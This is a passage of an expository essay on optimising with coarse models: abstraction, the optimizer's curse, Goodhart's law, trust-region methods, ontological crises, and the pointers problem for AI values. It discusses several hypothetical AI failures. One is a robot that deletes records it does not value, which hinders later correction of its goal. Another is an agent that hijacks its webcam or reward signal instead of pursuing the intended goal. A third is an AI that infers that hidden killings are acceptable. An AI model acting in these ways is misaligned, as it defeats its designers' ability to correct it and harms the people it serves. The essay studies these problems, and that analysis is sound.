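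Planning effort also affects how people divide a task. In *Structurally guided task decomposition in spatial navigation tasks* (2023), 40 people solved mazes that offered a choice between two subtasks. The best routes were equally long, but one was harder to plan. After the third maze, most people chose the one easier to plan.

Switching between simplified models also takes effort. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) proposes that people try to avoid this effort as well as the effort of handling detail, and reports two experiments in support. This could explain why people who are good at simplifying a problem sometimes get stuck in an unhelpful way of seeing it. Suppose easy decisions need a coarse model that takes 2 units of effort to use, hard ones need a fine model that takes 5, and each switch takes 4. If easy and hard decisions alternate, an agent that always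 switches spends an average of 7.5 units per decision. An agent that always uses the fine model spends only 5, even though half of its decisions don't need that much detail.

### Detail that only a later goal needs

All these methods evaluate detail by its usefulness for a given goal. This makes the savings possible, but it can leave the agent badly prepared for a different goal.

Suppose a household robot's reward depends only on how fast it delivers parcels. Whether the baby is asleep doesn't affect its speed, so the robot can merge "asleep" and "awake". Here ε is 0, so the loss is correctly zero under the bound of Abel and colleagues. Then the family explains that the robot shouldn't take its noisy short cut past a sleeping baby. The short cut now gains 1 if the baby is awake and loses 10 if the baby is asleep, and the baby is asleep for one delivery in twenty. A robot that can tell the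 difference gains 0.95 per delivery on average, compared with 0.45 for one that can't and always takes the short cut. The distinction is therefore now worth 0.5 per delivery.

Bisimulation preserves the most detail of the five kinds, but it has the same problem. It compares the rewards of the current task, so it also drops a variable that has no effect on them. If the agent had to be ready for every possible reward, it couldn't merge any states, because any two states would differ under some reward.

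### Preparing for several goals

One remedy is to choose an abstraction that works for a family of goals. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees that cover a distribution of tasks. Walsh and colleagues have the agent solve a sample of tasks and keep every variable that mattered in any of them.

The number of states can grow quickly as a model covers more goals. If ten goals each depend on a different yes-or-no fact, a model for one goal needs two states, but a model for all ten may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Sampling can also miss a rare need, as Walsh and colleagues acknowledge. If a variable matters in one task out of a hundred, a sample of 50 tasks has a 61% chance of missing it, and getting the chance below 5% takes about 300 tasks. A larger sample doesn't help with a kind of goal that has never come up.

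Learning for many goals can be harder than learning for one, even with a perfect abstraction. An agent's estimates may be accurate enough for any goal chosen beforehand, yet fail for one that happens to depend on their errors. Kandemir and Çelikok study the worst case, in which an adversary looks at the agent's data before choosing its next goal and starting point. They find that in a problem with *S* states, every agent's total loss can be about *S*^(1/4) times what it would be with a fixed goal, or about √*S* times for agents that don't use past goals as evidence about the world. With 10,000 states, these factors are 10 and 100. Goals that the adversary fixes before the agent starts add no loss, even if the agent doesn't know them in advance, so the extra loss comes from goals that depend on what the agent has learned. A family correcting its robot probably falls somewhere between these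 two cases.

### Keeping the means to refine

The agent can also use a coarse model while keeping the detailed records it built the model from. When its goal changes, it recalculates the rewards for everything it has recorded and chooses a new abstraction. Kandemir and Çelikok analyse one such agent, whose average loss per task shrinks towards zero as it gains experience, even if an adversary chooses the goals. But their proof assumes that one of the agent's candidate abstractions captures everything the goals depend on. The agent also has to store its full history and search through it again for each new goal.

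If the robot recorded only "parcel delivered", it can start watching the baby now, but it can't learn from its earlier deliveries how often the short cut woke the baby.

An agent may also fail to notice that it needs more detail. Kandemir and Çelikok describe agents that judge an abstraction by how well it predicts its own coarse states. A model that merges two states with different best actions can do very well on this test, and the data the agent collects while using it may never reveal the mistake. For example, a robot that describes the hall only as "clear" or "blocked" could predict those labels perfectly and never discover that it was waking the baby. They recommend judging abstractions by how well they predict value instead. This reveals mistakes that matter for the current goal, but not the loss of a distinction that only a later goal needs.

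Whether to keep such a distinction is another choice about how much detail is worth recording. Suppose recording whether the baby is asleep reduces the value of each delivery by 0.01, but would add 0.5 per delivery if the family turned out to care. If the chance of that is 5%, the average benefit is 0.025 and the robot should keep the records, but if it is 1%, the average benefit is only 0.005 and it should not. This calculation requires an estimate of the chance, which nobody can make for a goal that nobody has thought of.

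The calculation also assumes that the robot counts the family's future goal as a benefit. A robot that values only fast deliveries would see no value in the records and delete them to save resources. Designers who expect to correct such an agent's goal later therefore have to require it to keep the records, or give it a reason to value goals it doesn't yet have.

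## What goes wrong when an agent optimises inside a coarse model?

Suppose a grower uses a coarse model to compare 100 heating plans that are equally good. The model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and they are as likely to be too high as too low. The grower picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one the model overestimates most. That overestimate averages about 2.5, so the grower expects an advantage of about 2.5 that doesn't exist.

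Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. When the options are equally good, the average disappointment grows from 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error for three options to 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. An agent that searches more plans with the same model therefore overrates the plan it chooses by more.

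The effect is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives these figures for three options, in standard deviations of the error:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates using Bayesian methods. If the true values of the plans have a standard deviation of *s* and the errors one of *e*, and both follow a bell curve, the grower should multiply each estimate's distance from the average by

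*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

With *s* = *e* = 1, the best of 100 estimates is about 3.5 above average, and the adjusted figure is half that. If the plans are all equal, *s* is 0 and the adjustment removes the whole apparent advantage.

The adjustment changes which plan ranks first only if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the average is 0 and *s* is 1. An unusual plan's estimate of 3, with an error of 2, shrinks to 0.6, while a familiar plan's estimate of 1.5, with an error of 0.5, shrinks only to 1.2, so the grower should choose the familiar plan.

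*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, and the program keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, shrinking the winners' apparent advantages cut the average error from 5.0 points to 0.6. But neither a Bayesian acceptance rule nor a second check on held-back questions beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs. The corrections improved the estimates much more than the choices. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a related point about randomised experiments, where the best correction depends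 on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate the winner's value accurately or make the best choice.

### A model that is right almost everywhere

To bound the agent's loss, we have to bound the coarse model's error in every state. In practice, people usually check a model on typical states, but the agent's search may lead to a state that isn't typical.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example of a treatment with adjustable strength. Its benefit rises in a straight line to 100 as the strength increases to 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at full strength. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to data from every strength. The line is wrong by at most 1.5 for 99% of strengths, but it is highest at full strength, where it predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. Unlimited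 data wouldn't help, and a second line fitted to fresh data would give the same wrong answer, because a straight line can't represent the drop.

They also simulated the placement of refugees in cities, and designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A published method for choosing placements and estimating their benefit still reported a gain in employment of about 60%, within the range of 22–75% reported by studies of real placements. The simulation doesn't imply that those gains were false, and other researchers have since confirmed gains without relying on a predictive model. But the original method would have reported a large gain whether or not there was one. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues reviewed, 53 estimated the benefit from a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decision.

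The harder the agent searches, the larger its error can be. Suppose it draws *N* candidates from its usual distribution and keeps the one with the highest estimate. It is at most *N* times as likely as usual to choose any particular candidate, so its mean squared error is at most *N* times the usual one. The typical error can therefore grow by up to a factor of √*N*. A model with a typical error of 0.05 could be off by 0.5 after a search through 100 candidates. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that the agent's loss does grow at about this rate in some problems.

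### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a measure can stop it from tracking the goal. The table applies them to a household that wants warm bedrooms but judges its heating by the hall thermostat.

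| Form | What happens | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high measure also selects for favourable error | The plan with the warmest hall is partly one that happens to favour the hall |
| Extremal | The search reaches states where the usual relationship fails | Above 75 degrees, the hall keeps warming but the bedroom radiators are already at their limit |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal | A heater under the thermostat raises the reading and leaves the bedrooms cold |
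| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the measure | A landlord who must keep the reading high moves the thermostat next to the boiler |

Coarse-graining produces the regressional form of Goodhart's law whenever the aggregation map merges states of different value, because the unrecorded differences act as noise. It also produces one kind of extremal failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. A modeller drops terms that are small in the states observed so far, and the search then moves to states where those terms are large. An effective theory in physics fails this way near its cut-off energy. Another kind of extremal failure, which can also affect a fine model, comes from a change in how the world behaves, such as the change in wind patterns above a certain height.

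Coarse-graining can lead to causal failures when it combines parts with different effects into one variable, such as total cholesterol. Causal failures can also occur without any simplification, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of someone who builds so many windmills that the windmills slow the wind. Adversarial failures require another agent, but such an agent can exploit, unnoticed, any distinction that a coarse model drops.

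Demski and Garrabrant consider the regressional form the easiest to handle, since Bayesian adjustment addresses it, and the extremal form harder to anticipate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. Which version applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution, that is, on how common very large errors are. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common.

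### Checking the coarse model during the search

An aircraft designer may be able to run a fine simulation of a wing a few dozen times, but not at every step of a long search. A coarse simulation is fast enough for that, but Alexandrov warns in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* that changes which improve a design in the coarse model may not improve it in the fine one. Engineers had long dealt with this by limiting how far the design could move before running the fine simulation again, but they set the limits by intuition.

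Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, replaced intuition with a rule. The "trust region" is the area around the current design in which the engineer relies on the coarse model. For an objective that the engineer wants to increase, the method repeats these steps:

1. Correct the coarse model so that its value and slope match the fine model's at the current point. Adding a straight-line correction is enough.
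2. Find the best point in the corrected coarse model within the trust region.
3. Run the fine model at that point, and divide the actual gain by the predicted gain.
4. Move there if the fine model's value has improved. Otherwise, stay put.
5. Shrink the region if the ratio is low (typically below 0.10), enlarge it if the ratio is high (above 0.75), and otherwise leave it alone.

Suppose the true value of a setting *x* is 2*x* − *x*², the coarse model gives 2*x* − 0.5*x*², and the search starts at 0. Both formulas have value 0 and slope 2 at 0, so the coarse model needs no correction yet. Its optimum is at *x* = 2, where it predicts a value of 2. The true value there is 0, no better than at the start, so the engineer rejects the step and halves the region's radius to 1.

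The best point within the smaller region is *x* = 1. The coarse model predicts a gain of 1.5 and the actual gain is 1, a ratio of 0.67, so the engineer accepts the step and keeps the radius. At *x* = 1 the true value is 1 and the slope is 0, while the coarse model has value 1.5 and slope 1. Subtracting 0.5 + (*x* − 1) corrects both and gives

1 − 0.5(*x* − 1)².

The corrected model is highest at *x* = 1, the true optimum, so the search stops there. The model is still wrong elsewhere, giving 0.5 instead of 0 at *x* = 2, but the engineer no longer has any reason to try that point.

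The method works because matching the slopes makes the coarse model accurate for short steps. From the starting point, the ratio for a step of length *h* is (2 − *h*)/(2 − 0.5*h*), which is 0 for a step of 2, 0.67 for a step of 1 and 0.97 for a step of 0.1. If the slope isn't zero, the engineer will eventually find an acceptable step by shrinking the region.

Alexandrov and colleagues base their convergence result on a theorem by the mathematician Michael Powell. It assumes that

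- the fine objective can't increase without limit, and its slope changes smoothly
- the curvature of the corrected coarse models stays within a fixed bound
- each step has a predicted gain of at least a fixed fraction of what the slope alone would suggest is available within the region.

From any starting point, the search then reaches points where the fine objective's slope is as close to zero as one likes. With a slightly stricter rule for accepting steps, the slope converges to zero. Such a point is usually a local optimum, so if the objective has two peaks, the search may end on the lower one.

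The ratio can also guide the choice of model. Alexandrov and colleagues suggest trying a coarser model after very good predictions and a finer one after poor predictions. *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes a version that includes machine-learned models and has a weaker guarantee. This version may reject candidates forever, but if it stops, the fine objective's slope there is close to zero.

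### When this check isn't available

The wing designer loses only some computer time when a step is rejected. An agent without a fine model may have to test a plan by carrying it out, so it can reject a step only after taking it. A household can turn down a heater that made the room too hot, but it can't undo a cracked pipe. Taking short steps helps if the damage builds up gradually, but not if it starts suddenly.

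The agent may also lack the resources to run any fine checks. If it knows the fine equations, it can sometimes estimate the error from the residual instead. Even with a fine model, the method needs an objective with an informative slope, which the grower's count of hot rooms doesn't have. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes versions that don't need slopes, but they still need fine evaluations.

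A fine model that leaves out something the agent values is more dangerous, because the check seems to succeed. Suppose damp ruins the herbs, and both of the grower's models track temperature but not humidity. The predicted and actual gains would agree closely, so the grower would enlarge the trust region and move faster towards a plan that ruins the crop. According to the 2018 survey, almost all methods of this kind treat the fine model as the truth.

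### Searching less, or more cautiously

An agent without a reliable check can still limit how hard it optimises. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Usual probability | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

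The estimate ranks the two common outputs correctly but puts the rare bad one first. A single random draw has an average true value of 0.74. If the agent draws four outputs and keeps the one with the highest estimate, the average rises to 0.84, because the agent usually finds a good output and seldom draws a bad one. With 19 draws, the average falls slightly below that of a single draw, and with 100 it falls to 0.47.

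Even a little optimisation can reduce true value when the agent relies on a flawed estimate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two such estimates on a small set of outputs with an average true value of 0.31. When the estimate overrates outputs that are initially rare, the average rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as the agent optimises harder. When the estimate most overrates an output that is already common, the average falls from the start.

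Even when some optimisation helps, Huang and colleagues note that the agent may be unable to know how many candidates it can safely draw, especially since the number can differ between questions. They propose a cautious rule that limits how much more likely an output can become than it usually is. The agent considers only outputs whose estimates exceed a threshold set by a caution parameter. It chooses each with a probability proportional to its usual probability times the amount by which its estimate exceeds the threshold. Huang and colleagues prove that the rule's guaranteed performance doesn't get worse as the agent draws more candidates. When language models answered school mathematics problems, drawing more candidates eventually reduced accuracy if the top-rated answer was kept, but not if the cautious rule was used.

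In the three-output example, a caution parameter of 0.07 makes the agent choose the good output about 96% of the time, for an average value of 0.88. This is higher than the simpler rule achieves with any number of draws. With a parameter of 0.001, the average falls to 0.69. The agent still has to choose a level of caution, and the best level depends on how inaccurate the estimates are, which it may not know.

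*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a highly capable agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect description of what its designer wants. The paper proves a lower limit on how much information the description must contain for the result to be safe. The limit is higher when good outcomes are rare and when the designer can't predict which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose safe performance means a score of at least 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal reliably scores about 0.001, and no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The designer must then supply about 4 billion bits. The proof assumes that outcomes, or groups of similar outcomes, have independent values, so the designer can't learn anything about outcomes outside a group from finding that one inside it is bad. If values follow broader patterns,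 a shorter description might be enough.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, in favour of limited optimisation. However little information the designer can supply, some description combined with some level of optimisation will do better than acting with no information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right level, and they note that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the good it can do.

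## What happens to a goal when the model it was stated in is replaced?

An agent sometimes has to replace its model instead of refining it, and the new model may not contain the things its goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal is easy to state in terms of how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal gives a value to every arrangement of atoms but to no quantum state, so the agent can't compare plans until it translates the goal.

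Physicists have solved this case, because quantum physics has its own definition of temperature, which agrees with the classical one under ordinary conditions. An agent that replaces its model on its own has no rule to look up for translating the old concept into the new model, and de Blanc proposes a way for it to find one.

### Finding a map between two models

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. That state then determines the probability of each observation. The old and new models have the same actions and observations, because these depend on the agent's body, not its model.

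Let *U* be the goal, defined on the old states, and let φ be a map that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. The agent reads the old goal through the map:

value of a new state = average of *U* over the old states that φ assigns to it.

If the new model is just a finer version of the old one, φ can be the aggregation map.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for those names, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to an exact match. He expects the models to resemble each other somewhat because both describe the same reality.

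To measure the match, he adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) With both maps, the agent can use either model to imitate the other, an idea related to bisimulation. To imitate the new model, the agent translates a new state into old terms, works out the effect of an action in the old model, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict similar observations for matching states.

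De Blanc scores each imitation by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the imitated model gives each outcome a probability *p* and the imitation gives it *q*, the divergence is the sum of

*p* ln(*p*/*q*)

over all outcomes. It is zero for a perfect imitation and infinite if the imitation rules out something that the other model allows. A program adds up the divergences for every state and action and searches for the φ and ψ with the lowest total.

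### Four cells become five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc sees a weak case for stopping one cell short, since the corridor is longer than expected, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive.

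He used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change can improve, even if a better map exists. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying that map to a different goal, which is to stand in the old third cell.

| New cell | Old cell or cells | Value if the goal is old cell 4 | Value if the goal is old cell 3 |
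|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal stays at the right end, as intuition suggests, largely because of the sensor. If φ sent the new fifth cell to the old third cell, the old model would predict "neither end" where the new model predicts "right end", and the divergence would be infinite. The new middle cell has no single counterpart in the old model, so φ splits it almost evenly between two old cells.

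Neither model can match the other perfectly, because crossing the new corridor takes four steps and crossing the old one takes three. For example, a step right from new cell 2 should lead to new cell 3. In the old model, the same step leads from cell 2 to cell 3, but ψ translates old cell 3 as new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and as new cell 3 with probability only 0.283. This one prediction adds ln(1/0.283) ≈ 1.26 to the score.

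De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the new middle cell is recovered with a probability of only 0.276.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor example needs only two maps of 20 entries each, but if the old model describes the world with 20 yes-or-no facts and the new one with 30, each map has 2⁵⁰ entries, or about a million billion. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, and when their states are continuous.

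### Behaviour without reasons

The corridor is an easy test because the agent's sensor can identify the cell it wants. The old third cell is a harder case because it was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and these are different cells in the new corridor. De Blanc's map gives the full value to new cell 4, one step from the right end, and half the value to new cell 3.

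That suits an agent that wanted to be near something at the right end. But suppose the agent wanted the third cell because a lamp hangs two steps from the left wall. It should now go to cell 3, but the map sends it to cell 4. Both agents stated their goal as the same list of values for the four cells, without reasons. A method that uses only the two models and that list can't distinguish the agents, so it must be wrong about one of them.

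The method also fails when an agent values a difference that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose a family cares whether the ring in a drawer is their grandmother's original or a perfect copy, and the two behave identically in every test the old model includes. Swapping "original" and "copy" in both maps leaves the score unchanged, so the search could return a translation in which the family wants the copy. De Blanc's first requirement, that names don't matter, makes this unavoidable.

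When what an agent values has no counterpart in the new model, the method still produces a translation. For example, if an agent wants to keep the ghosts in a house calm and then adopts a model without ghosts, the program will match "calm ghosts" with whichever new states behave most like them, perhaps a house whose floorboards don't creak. A high mismatch score could serve as a warning, but de Blanc sets no level at which the agent should reject the translation. And because every translated value is an average of old ones, no state in the new model can be worth more than the best state in the old one.

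In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion from 2011, a reader asked why de Blanc scored maps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when the two distributions swap places. In the corridor, measuring the divergence the other way round would have given his best map an infinite score, because the real step from new cell 2 never leads to cell 4, but the imitation gives that outcome a probability of 0.715. Another reader thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while the choice of ontology still raised many hard philosophical problems.

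### Avoiding translation

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's own observations, because these stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, which tries to maximise the signal in its reward channel. He finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds. Instead of making diamonds, it could arrange for something to take over its webcam and show it the pictures.

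A reader's comment on *Embedded World-Models* suggests that an agent should instead keep the model its values were first defined in, even as it adds others. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, thinks people do something similar. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. When a prankster replaces its everyday model of objects with particle physics, the program crashes because its goal is defined in terms of objects with shapes and colours. People avoid this because they go on thinking in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and use formulas from physics only where these help, so they never have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain.

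Dai doubts that this will work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. Planning is also difficult, because an agent that predicts a plan's outcome with the old model repeats that model's mistakes. If it uses the new model instead, it still needs a map like φ to express the predicted outcome in the old terms before it can value it.

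Yudkowsky's article shows that an agent can misapply its goal even if its beliefs and goal share one ontology from the start. This weakens one reply to de Blanc, which is that such an agent can't have a crisis because it will never abandon that ontology. Suppose engineers who know only classical atoms build an agent to make diamonds, which they define as carbon atoms each bound to four others. The agent can consider only hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a huge computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It would then try to maximise diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and nobody knows what it would do in ours.

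This agent behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but gives every universe made of quarks the same value. No plan is better than another in those universes, so only the remote possibility of a universe with fundamental atoms affects its choices. Its goal has not changed, but it no longer applies to any diamond that exists.

A critic commenting below the article argues that the problem arises only because, in the example, someone writes a model of the world by hand and points to the diamonds in it. If an agent instead learns what a word refers to from its perceptions, the critic says, the same learning process can find the referent again under a new theory. This is a good reply to the story about the simulated universe, but such learning may still leave the agent unsure about cases that the old theory didn't distinguish.

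### Rescuing the old goal

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for such changes: if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should value that other thing in the same way. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake, and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky recommends that they value that motion rather than despair that the universe contains no fundamental heat, because the motion is the heat they cared about all along.

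Yudkowsky admits that consistency doesn't require this. An agent that stops caring about warmth altogether is just as consistent as one that values moving particles, and neither would want to become the other. He is appealing to people who are still undecided. He thinks it would be odd to end up valuing nothing because physics doesn't match the concepts people were born with.

Some rescues are less straightforward. Suppose people valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, and then discovered that the two are physically different. They could go on valuing both, or the discovery could change how they feel about one of them.

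A goal can also depend on a false theory. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. If they then learned that caloric doesn't exist, they could give up on warmth or look for whatever most resembles caloric, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky prefers a third option, returning to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and connecting it to the new physics. Someone who stops believing that goodness is whatever God commands has the same three options.

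De Blanc's method can only look for the closest match in the new model, because it has no record of how the agent came to hold the values it translates. An agent could return to its reasons for valuing caloric only if it had recorded them. The example of the lamp in the corridor requires the same kind of record.

Going back too far could lose something important. Yudkowsky notes that people may have reached principles such as equal rights partly through factual mistakes, such as the belief that God created all souls equal. Discarding every principle with a mistake in its history might discard these too, but keeping every explicit principle would preserve many that are incoherent or evil. Yudkowsky leaves open how to decide which to keep.

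Dai is less confident that a rescue will always be possible. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would want a principled translation, but evolution put our everyday models together piece by piece, and they may not have one. A reader replied that the problem is that too many translations fit, not too few. Another pointed out that losing something because it isn't real is much harder than losing it because it isn't fundamental. Heat is real but not fundamental, which makes it a favourable example for Yudkowsky's rule.

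People also disagree about which real cases count as ontological crises. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* presents a believer's loss of faith as a clear example. Dai considers it a mild one at most, because a model containing gods, people and matter can already describe a world with no gods. The example is therefore weak evidence that people could cope with a larger change.

### When several translations fit

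Even after finding a good translation, an agent sometimes has to make a value judgement that the facts don't settle. When the diamond-maker learns about neutrons, it finds that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but form the same bonds. It then has to decide whether diamonds made from carbon-14 count. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but have smaller frontal cortices.

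An agent could give each translation a probability and maximise the average value. Suppose it thinks "diamond" is equally likely to include or exclude diamonds made from carbon-14, and it can make either 100 ordinary diamonds or 250 from carbon-14. The second plan has an average value of 125, compared with 100 for the first, so the agent chooses the second, even though it will have made nothing of value if carbon-14 diamonds don't count.

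Yudkowsky recommends asking the programmers instead, especially when the readings favour different plans. In the example, an agent that asks first will make 250 diamonds if carbon-14 counts and 100 if it doesn't, for an average of 175. Asking is therefore worth up to 50 diamonds.

An agent that asks its programmers needs a concept of "programmer", and a new theory can unsettle that concept too. If the agent's goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, an agent that finds only quantum fields may not know whom to ask. Demski and Garrabrant describe a further problem for a helper that understands much more than the people it serves. They compare this helper to an adult who wants to help a toddler pursue its own goals. The adult may see that the toddler's picture of the world makes no sense, and may find that the right questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything.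 The programmers' answer about carbon-14 could likewise depend on how the agent phrases its question.

The agent could also store a description that helps it find what it values, and search again each time its model changes. For diamonds, Yudkowsky suggests looking for things bound to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedral arrangement, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Both searches assume that the new model represents objects or causes in a form the agent can search, and both can return more than one match.

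### Are high-level values safer?

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that high-level values survive changes in low-level physics, and the history of heat supports this. People wanted warm houses both before and after physicists gave up the caloric theory of heat, because the concept of a warm house did not depend on that theory. But Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes.

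Such a change doesn't require new physics. Yudkowsky expects an artificial agent to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes another route in *Value systematization*, his term for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare.

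The broader value can then change the ones beneath it. Suppose a parent always gives two children equal pocket money, and comes to see this as a way to maximise their total enjoyment. Suppose also that a child's enjoyment grows with the square root of the money. If the children enjoy money equally, splitting £10 equally gives the most total enjoyment, and the old rule looks like a special case of the new value. But if one child enjoys money twice as much as the other, total enjoyment is highest when that child gets £8 and the other gets £2. As long as the children were alike, the parent's behaviour would not have shown which value the parent was following.

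Ngo sees a similar shift in how people judge harmless acts that break a taboo, such as eating a dead person who had consented to it. Many Westerners treat avoiding harm as the basic moral value and other values, such as purity, as means to it. These Westerners condemn such acts much less often than people with less systematic values do.

Values don't have to change in this way, though. Ngo expects agents to weigh simplicity against what he calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals. He thinks people rarely feel an urge to systematise their tastes in food, for example. He expects early general-purpose AI systems to be more conservative than people, because these systems have more capacity to store complicated values. His argument is conceptual, with no measurements, so the strength of either tendency remains an open question.

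Conservatism also has drawbacks. Values that an agent hasn't systematised often give no clear answer in new situations, or they conflict and the agent has no procedure for deciding between them. A parent whose rules are to give equally to each child and to give more to the child in greater need can't follow both when only one child needs a winter coat. Either choice requires the parent to interpret the rules in a new way.

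Simplicity also depends on the model an agent already has. Ngo argues that a value is easier to adopt if the agent can express it with the concepts it uses to predict the world. For example, "do what God wants" is a simple value if the agent's model includes God, and a strange one otherwise. Changing the model can therefore change which broader values seem natural, even if every older value can be translated exactly into the new model.

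## Which concepts survive a change of model?

De Blanc's method returns a translation even when the new model contains nothing like the agent's goal concept. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth asks when a second model will contain a match for such a concept. He starts, in *The Pointers Problem*, by noting that people mostly value things they infer rather than observe, which statisticians call latent variables. For example, a parent wants a child to be happy but sees only a smile, which may be forced.

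Another agent can't learn such a goal just from which scenes people like. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower when the pictures show mass graves but misses massacres that the pictures don't show. The AI may then conclude that killings are acceptable as long as they stay out of the news. Having the person rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't help much, because the person can't predict all their effects. Behaviour doesn't reveal everything either, since someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

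The helper therefore needs something in its own model that matches the person's latent variable. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means. The concept "ghost" probably corresponds to nothing in the world. The concept "tree" is more likely to correspond to something, because trees form a pattern that recurs in many places. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

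### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea of a recurring pattern into two conditions. Suppose an observer divides a system into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two patches of air in a room. A latent variable is natural if it satisfies

- **mediation**: given the variable, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂
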